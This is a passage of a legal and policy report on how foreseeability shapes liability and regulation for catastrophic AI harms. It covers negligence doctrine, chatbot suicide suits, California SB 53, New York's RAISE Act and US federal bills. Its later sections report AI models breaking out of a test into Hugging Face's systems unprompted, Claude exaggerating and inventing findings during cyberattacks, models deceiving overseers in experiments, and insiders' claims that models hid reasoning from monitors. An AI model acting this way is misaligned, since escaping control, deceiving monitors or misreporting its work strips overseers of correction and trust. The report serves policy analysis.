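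A finding that the epidemic was unforeseeable helps the developer much more than a low estimate of P. If a judge makes that finding when deciding on duty, the case ends before anyone compares $2 million with $5 million. If the jury makes it when considering breach, it leaves the $500 billion out of the calculation, and the developer owes the precaution only if some other foreseeable harm justifies it. A developer therefore has good reason to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable when it could prove only that the catastrophe was improbable. The High Court of Australia treated foreseeability and probability as separate questions in *Wyong*, and American courts need to do the same to apply Hand's test to rare disasters.

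A developer would not have a complete defence just because its rivals had also left out the blocking system. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost without it. But courts usually treat a firm's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

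Judges rarely ask jurors to do this arithmetic, and Keating argues that the law should require more than a balance of costs and benefits where physical injury is at stake. But the formula shows what the two sides in such a case would argue about.

### Judging the risk after the disaster

A developer has to estimate P before it releases a model, but a jury estimates it after the accident. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much this difference in timing matters in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants considered, as if at an administrative hearing, whether a city should pay for precautions to protect a riverside property owner from future flooding. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had caused damage, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

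Twenty-four percent of those who judged in advance thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those who knew about the flood found the city negligent for not taking it. Those who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been. A third group also judged after the flood, with a procedure designed to reduce the effect of hindsight, but its answers did not differ significantly from those of the other group that knew about the flood.

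The experiment suggests that juries will tend to favour claimants on breach. This tendency could easily decide a catastrophe case, where the result may depend on whether P was 1 in 250,000 or 1 in a million. Jurors who have just lived through an epidemic are unlikely to believe that it was a one-in-a-million event. However, the participants were judging a flood, a familiar kind of risk, so the effect may differ in size for an unprecedented disaster.

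Abungu trusts juries to decide breach and proximate cause, partly because they have handled difficult scientific evidence before. He also notes that courts try to judge defendants only on what they knew or should have known at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that this is hard even when the science is simple. The results also help explain why developers want judges to dispose of claims early, although judges also know about the accident and may have the same difficulty.

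### The chatbot cases

The first major suits about general-purpose models mostly concern what chatbots have said to individual users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the death of Sewell Setzer III. At 14, he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, and became strongly attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

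The defendants asked the court to dismiss the negligence claim, arguing that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty. Under Florida law, a defendant normally has a duty to prevent someone's suicide only if it has taken custody or control of that person, and the court found no authority for treating control over an app the same way. But the court did find a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk.

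According to the complaint, the defendants had known about the dangers for years. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. The court concluded that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public. It did not specify which harm was foreseeable, or ask whether anyone could have foreseen that a teenager would fall in love with a fictional character. The court's approach is close to the broad one that Abungu recommends.

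The ruling does not establish that anyone was negligent, because the court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. No jury will now consider breach or proximate cause in her case, because the parties agreed to settle it along with four related suits (Ramakrishnan, citing a January 2026 news report). The ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope. Developers may also have other defences, including that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. The court was "not prepared" to hold this at that stage, but another court could decide differently.

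In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan (2026) cites the complaint but no ruling on it.

California law gives the parents some help in establishing a duty of care. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should consider foreseeability at a fairly general level when deciding whether to exempt a defendant from the ordinary duty of care. Under a newer California statute, a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, though it can still dispute foreseeability. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the state's courts,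 including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

A suit in Florida is a closer parallel to catastrophic misuse, because the victims were not the ones using the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. The company argued that it could not have known about the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

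The first of these arguments depends on asking only whether OpenAI could have foreseen this man's plans, and it may well have been unable to. But if the court follows *Garcia* on duty, it will instead ask whether releasing ChatGPT created a general risk that users would harm others, and whether OpenAI could control that risk. What OpenAI knew about the shooter would then matter mainly to breach and proximate cause.

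A criminal's decision to attack can also break the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues say the modern trend is to protect the defendant on this ground only if the crime was unforeseeable. They expect public warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgement of the danger, to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable. In 2024 they also imagined a developer whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a developer would have difficulty calling a similar incident unforeseeable.

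### Losses larger than the company

A developer can be clearly liable for a catastrophe and still have little financial reason to prevent it, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that the developer in the $500 billion example has assets of $50 billion. Its expected cost from the epidemic is 1/100,000 × $50 billion, or $500,000. The $2 million precaution would therefore cost shareholders more than it saves them, even though it is worth taking for society. It would pay for itself only if the company had assets of more than $200 billion, and a company's shares would be worth much less after such a disaster.

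Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability when it would be enormous. They conclude that tort law cannot replace regulation for the largest harms. The nuclear industry has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps US liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap makes it more likely that victims will be paid quickly, but it does not limit the damage an accident could do.

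Weil's solution is to make developers pay for part of the catastrophic risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose leaving out a safeguard creates an expected loss of $5 million from disasters too large for the company to pay for, and also a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that it can pay for. If the smaller accident happens, the court would add $50 million to the ordinary damages. The company therefore faces an expected cost of $5 million from the added damages, equal to the expected loss from the disasters. Weil would add these damages only to the extent that precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

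The idea deals directly with the problem of insolvency, but it would require large changes to the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, so an extra $50 million would be hard to defend if the smaller accident did $1 million of damage. The method depends on smaller accidents happening first, so it would do little about a disaster that came without warning. It might also encourage companies to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil also suggests that legislatures require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer would then have to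 persuade an insurer that a model was safe enough before training or releasing it.

### Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence

Many scholars would rather replace negligence with stricter rules. Weil, for example, would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city, to some advanced AI systems. A developer would be liable even if it had been careful. Foreseeability would still matter, because the rule applies only to activities that create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm despite reasonable care. Courts have been reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous.

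Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence as the basis for liability and improve it. Negligence already covers harms that product liability might miss, such as those from a model that a company uses only internally or that is stolen because the company failed to secure it. But it provides a remedy for purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cases in which a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer.

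He would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned. The family in the hospital case could then reach a jury without an expert witness to explain what the developer did wrong. This would make breach easier to prove, but the developer could still argue that the death was unforeseeable.

The defence is qualified because liability may discourage companies from studying the risks of their models, as Rane also fears. A test that reveals a danger makes it foreseeable, and the results may become evidence against the company. In *Garcia*, concerns that Google's employees had raised helped to establish the duty. The claimant would have had less evidence if the employees had never looked into the matter. The rule on constructive knowledge only partly corrects this disincentive. Ramakrishnan therefore considers it urgent to give the government or neutral experts the power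 to ensure that developers investigate these risks before anyone is hurt.

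## California and New York: laws that name the catastrophes

In a negligence suit, lawyers argue after a disaster about how to describe it. California's legislature settled much of that argument in advance by naming the catastrophes in a statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to resemble SB 53, takes effect a year later.

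### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

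- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

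SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk, forbid the release of dangerous models, or require developers to compensate victims, though it leaves ordinary negligence claims intact.

### The work left for "foreseeable"

The list is more specific than "harm to public safety" but less specific than an exact chain of events. At this stage, the word "foreseeable" excludes very little, because a large developer's framework must describe how it tests for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer therefore cannot leave loss of control out of the framework by dismissing it as science fiction.

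The foreseeability requirement matters more when a developer has to report an incident. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable, a literal reading would exclude a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. If a model helped a terrorist kill 60 people with a pathogen in a way that no expert had anticipated, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. A court would probably reject this, because the legislature named that kind of harm and, as in *Hughes*, an unexpected route to a foreseeable kind of harm is usually no excuse. A developer can't make this argument when it loses control of a model and someone is hurt, since SB 53 lists that incident separately, without a foreseeability test.

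The definition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks and report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection. But an employee will find it harder to show reasonable cause if most colleagues consider the danger fanciful.

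"Material", which SB 53 does not define, may exclude more risks than "foreseeable" does. A developer could accept that its model might escape and kill 50 people, put the chance at one in 100 million, and call the risk foreseeable but immaterial. SB 53's list of catastrophes largely rules out the objections that a catastrophe is unprecedented or that nobody can explain it, but a developer could still argue that an improbable catastrophe is not material. The law has no rule for thin evidence. Its closest provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

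### Outside the list

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Reciting a published paper on a virus therefore would not count, though combining 30 papers into a working protocol might. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

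The list also excludes some serious harms. The harm must come from a single incident, so 100 separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to would not qualify. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so an attack in which a hacker directs each step and uses the model as an assistant falls outside that category, even if it shuts down many hospitals. The list omits large-scale manipulation, which is one of the EU's four specified risks.

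The laws also mostly leave out near misses. Herbosch notes assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the Hugging Face break-in, and the text of SB 53 supports that view. Because the break-in injured nobody, OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the models had used deception to subvert the company's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state might therefore never learn of such incidents, even though they are some of the best evidence that larger ones are foreseeable.

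California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so a new kind of catastrophe will join the list only if legislators add it.

### SB 1047 and the demand for evidence

Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the Attorney General and to be able to turn off models under their direct control. The Attorney General could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

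In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Hers was the best-known version of this objection. Other opponents had different reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued the bill would harm American innovation.

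Newsom questioned the evidence for the bill's method more than the evidence for the risk. He did not call the catastrophes hypothetical, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He objected in particular that it selected models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models while imposing strict standards on large ones even when they performed basic functions.

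Wiener replied that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis patently absurd. This appealed to the drafters' standing but did not answer the point about size. He made a better argument in the same statement when he said that the companies building advanced AI themselves acknowledge that the risks are real and growing quickly.

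After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, and the legislature's findings in the bill cite the report as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk. SB 53 largely keeps the method Newsom had criticised, selecting models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. It differs more from SB 1047 in what it requires of developers.

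### How the wording changed

The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 and with New York's RAISE Act as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act before amendment | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the harm | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
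| Main test | Unreasonable risk | Unreasonable risk | Foreseeable and material risk |
| Other harms of similar gravity | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Ban on releasing a model that fails the test | Yes | Yes | No |

The most important change is from "unreasonable" to "foreseeable and material" risk. SB 1047 would have applied negligence law's weighing of risk against the burden of avoiding it to the decision to release a model. California instead adopted foreseeability, which is a lower threshold, and attached a much lighter duty to it.

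SB 1047 also had a category for other grave harms of comparable severity, which made it more flexible than SB 53 and easier to criticize as speculative. It covered models that gave people precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, so it would have applied to some attacks by human hackers that SB 53 leaves out. An intermediate draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final version does not.

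### New York's RAISE Act

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised by replacing much of the bill with California's wording and keeping several of the bill's original provisions.

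She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces "critical harm" with California's term "catastrophic risk" and apparently adopts California's definition too, including the "foreseeable and material" test and the lower threshold of 50 casualties.

The earlier text of New York's Act had its own foreseeability test, which was harder to meet. *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states' laws, reports that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An attack with a biological weapon is not the probable consequence of releasing any particular model, so a court could have read the test to exclude one of the catastrophes the Act was meant to cover. Borrowing California's wording removed that problem, although Hochul had asked for the change to make the law more precise, not broader.

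New York gives its regulator more power than California does. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write and enforce rules, and the state's Attorney General can enforce some obligations. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. If the office issued rules explaining what makes a risk "material", they would probably influence practice in both states, because the same few companies have to comply with both laws.

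### What developers have published

Anthropic released its framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and AI sabotage or loss of control. These categories are close to the ones listed in the statute.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written before SB 53 became law, set a much higher threshold. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To track a danger closely, the company also had to be able to identify a plausible causal pathway to the harm and measure the capability behind it. These conditions resemble a self-imposed foreseeability test. An attack that killed 200 people would fall below OpenAI's threshold but well above California's, so a developer that relied only on a definition like OpenAI's would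 not satisfy SB 53.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. This early dispute was about the wording of the framework, not foreseeability. SB 53 makes a developer follow rules it wrote itself, so ambiguous drafting works in the developer's favour.

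The Midas Project could not sue, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how well the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to give the legislature its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

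The comparison does not mention a foreseeability test in any of the three, and the powers it describes depend on other questions:

- *FRONTIER Act* (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version): independent organisations would evaluate models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- *MONITOR Act* (Senator Adam Schiff, introduced on 3 December): a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
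- *SAFE AI Act* (a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy): government evaluators inside the companies would test models against federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a developer must satisfy the regulator before release, so it gains little by arguing that nobody could foresee a particular disaster. The SAFE AI Act would also include an emergency power over models that pose what Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues expect that power to take effect almost at once and most of the other measures after 18 months.

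Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, does use the word "foreseeable." According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

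The draft borrows from SB 53 but uses the foreseeability test for the opposite purpose. California requires developers to study and describe foreseeable risks, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a risk was both foreseeable and imminent before it could act. Imminence would be hard to show for a biological weapon, because an attacker might need a year to make one after getting a model's help. By the time the attack was imminent, blocking the model would achieve little. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

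Other proposals concern compensation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make developers liable when a failure to exercise reasonable care was a "proximate cause" of harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That wording would bring most of negligence law's disputes over foreseeability into a federal statute. Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes as only a proposal so far, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

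The SAFE AI Act draft goes further, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If liability depended only on whether the developer intended the action, a developer could not escape liability by proving that nobody had foreseen it, and would have no equivalent of the EU's development risk defence. But the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that when Congress creates a right to sue, courts should presume that it covers only harm the defendant proximately caused. Unless the final text excludes that presumption, a developer whose model did something unprecedented could still argue that the damage was too remote.

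## Cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control: how evidence moved three risks, 2023 to 2026

California, New York and the EU all name cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in their rules on catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 the evidence for these risks was mostly expert opinion and a few small tests. It has since grown by different amounts for each, so whether a harm was foreseeable depends a good deal on the risk and on the month in which someone asks.

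### Which evidence counts for most

The strongest evidence is usually an incident, because nobody can call a thing impossible once it has happened. A controlled experiment is the next strongest. It compares people who have an AI model with people who don't, to show whether the model made the difference. An evaluation tests what a model can do, usually in an artificial setting, but it can't show whether anyone will use that ability to do harm. An expert forecast is the weakest, because it relies on the judgment of people who may have no track record of forecasting such events.

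The order can change with the question. After a real attack on a hospital, investigators may be unable to tell how much the AI contributed, and an experiment would be a better way to find out. A lack of incidents is also poor evidence of safety when the first one might be catastrophic.

The law does not follow this ranking exactly. In negligence, a forecast can matter even if little evidence supports it, because a reasonable firm takes a government agency's warning of danger seriously.

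### Cyberattack

In May 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) reported that several models could solve simple hacking exercises for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their computers, was already more worried about criminal use of such models. The NCSC (2024) annual review describes criminals using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would mean more attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

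In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Claude had also exaggerated its findings and invented some results.

Official warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 22 September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four developers had reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Martin also reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of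 software fixes. Experts had still not seen such a rise by 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

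On 1 December the NCSC called a new test result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which had no planted flaws.

An AI-assisted cyberattack is therefore no longer speculative in any of the four senses. It has happened, specialists can explain how, several governments and companies have documented it, and it is becoming common. A catastrophic attack is still unprecedented, and its probability is open to argument. The NCSC stresses that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This gives some reason to doubt that the present rise will lead to disaster. But the agency also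 expects worse attacks. The headline forecast in its *Cyber chief* (2026) is AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After *Hughes*, a developer that can foresee attacks on hospitals will struggle to argue that a much larger attack is a different kind of harm.

The reliance on cheap models also makes it easier to argue that the risk of cyberattack is no longer specific to the most advanced models and so is not a systemic risk under the EU's definition.

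### Biological weapons

The worry is that a model could give people who want to make a biological weapon the knowledge most of them lack. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing their work. They call the difference between the groups uplift.

The first studies found little evidence that AI models helped people plan biological attacks. RAND, an American research institute, had teams play terrorists planning one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 results as showing that using a model made little appreciable difference. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

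In 2025 developers began adding safeguards without proof that they were necessary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help a novice. In one of its small trials, people planning how to acquire a weapon scored 63% with the model and 25% without it. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent in July, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

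Two studies from February 2026 show why these companies found it hard to be sure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without leading models whose safety filters were off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no teacher or written procedure, to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked only at a computer.

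| Task | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: completing the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Computer: virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer: human pathogen test | 41.3% | 10.4% |

Models helped novices a great deal on the computer tests but did not measurably help them finish the laboratory work, partly because practical skill is hard to learn from text. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong materials.

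The laboratory result offers limited reassurance. Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with a model and five without, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Participants with a model got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models tested also date from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since.

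There is now an explanation of how a model could contribute to a biological attack. Such attacks have precedents, such as the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, but no attacker is known to have succeeded with a model's help. The evidence is no longer scant, though the two best studies suggest different conclusions. The probability of an attack is as uncertain as before, because trials measure how much a model helps someone who tries and can't measure how many people will try.

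### Loss of control

Of the three risks, loss of control began with the weakest evidence. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that autumn, the median chance given for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Because the estimate doubled with a change in wording, it does not measure the actual risk.

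In December 2024 the evaluation firm Apollo Research found in experiments that several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers when instructed to pursue a goal that conflicted with what the overseers wanted. The situations were contrived, and critics doubted that they showed much about ordinary use.

The second International AI Safety Report was published in February 2026. Over 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). They found early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that would allow one, and noted wide disagreement about how likely it is. They also found that models can behave differently depending on context, which AAP's *2026 International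 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes as a new challenge for safety testing.

The break-in at Hugging Face came five months later. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it had been evaluating two models, one unreleased (Alspach 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Nobody had told the models to attack the company. This was a small-scale loss of control, and it happened outside any researcher's contrived scenario.

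The newest evidence is harder to assess. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported claims by more than two dozen sources that recent internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some had concealed their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the tests. But the sources are familiar with the debates inside the companies, and in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes their claims. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

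Hugging Face's comparison to science fiction in 2025 rested on the claim that no mechanism for loss of control exists. That claim is no longer tenable, because training rewards a model for succeeding, and a capable model can learn that getting round a restriction is one way to succeed. Losses of control have now happened, though none has been both large and irreversible. The evidence is still limited because two or three companies hold most of the best of it, and nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority, which suggests that the methods are some way from settled.

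### How evidence becomes legal knowledge

Evidence makes a harm foreseeable to a firm only if the firm has that evidence or ought to have it. Claimants and regulators can prove this mainly through incidents, the firm's own documents and official warnings.

American courts often let a claimant use earlier accidents to show that a defendant was on notice of a danger, if those accidents were similar enough to the one in dispute. The Hugging Face incident probably put the whole industry on notice in July 2026. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and test results had already led people to expect that models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI described the incident as unprecedented, but the first event of its kind can still be predictable. Barry's evidence is about what the models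 could do, but a claimant would also want evidence that a model might do it without being asked. The experiments on deception are more useful for that.

An incident has this effect only if people hear about it. California's incident reports are confidential, so developers may learn nothing from a report that a competitor files.

Developers' safety documents are better proof, because they show what the firm knew, and a court will usually admit a party's own statements against it. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not rule out the danger from its model, it showed that it had considered the risk and thought it worth spending money on safeguards. The company could fairly reply that taking a precaution does not mean it expected the harm. That would help it argue that the harm was improbable, but would do little to show that the harm was unforeseeable. The American federal rule of evidence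 that stops claimants from using safety improvements to prove negligence would not protect the company either, because it covers only improvements made after the injury, and these safeguards were already in place.

The account in Mills would prove little in court, because an anonymous quotation in a news story is hearsay. It would be more useful to a claimant's lawyer deciding which internal test results to request.

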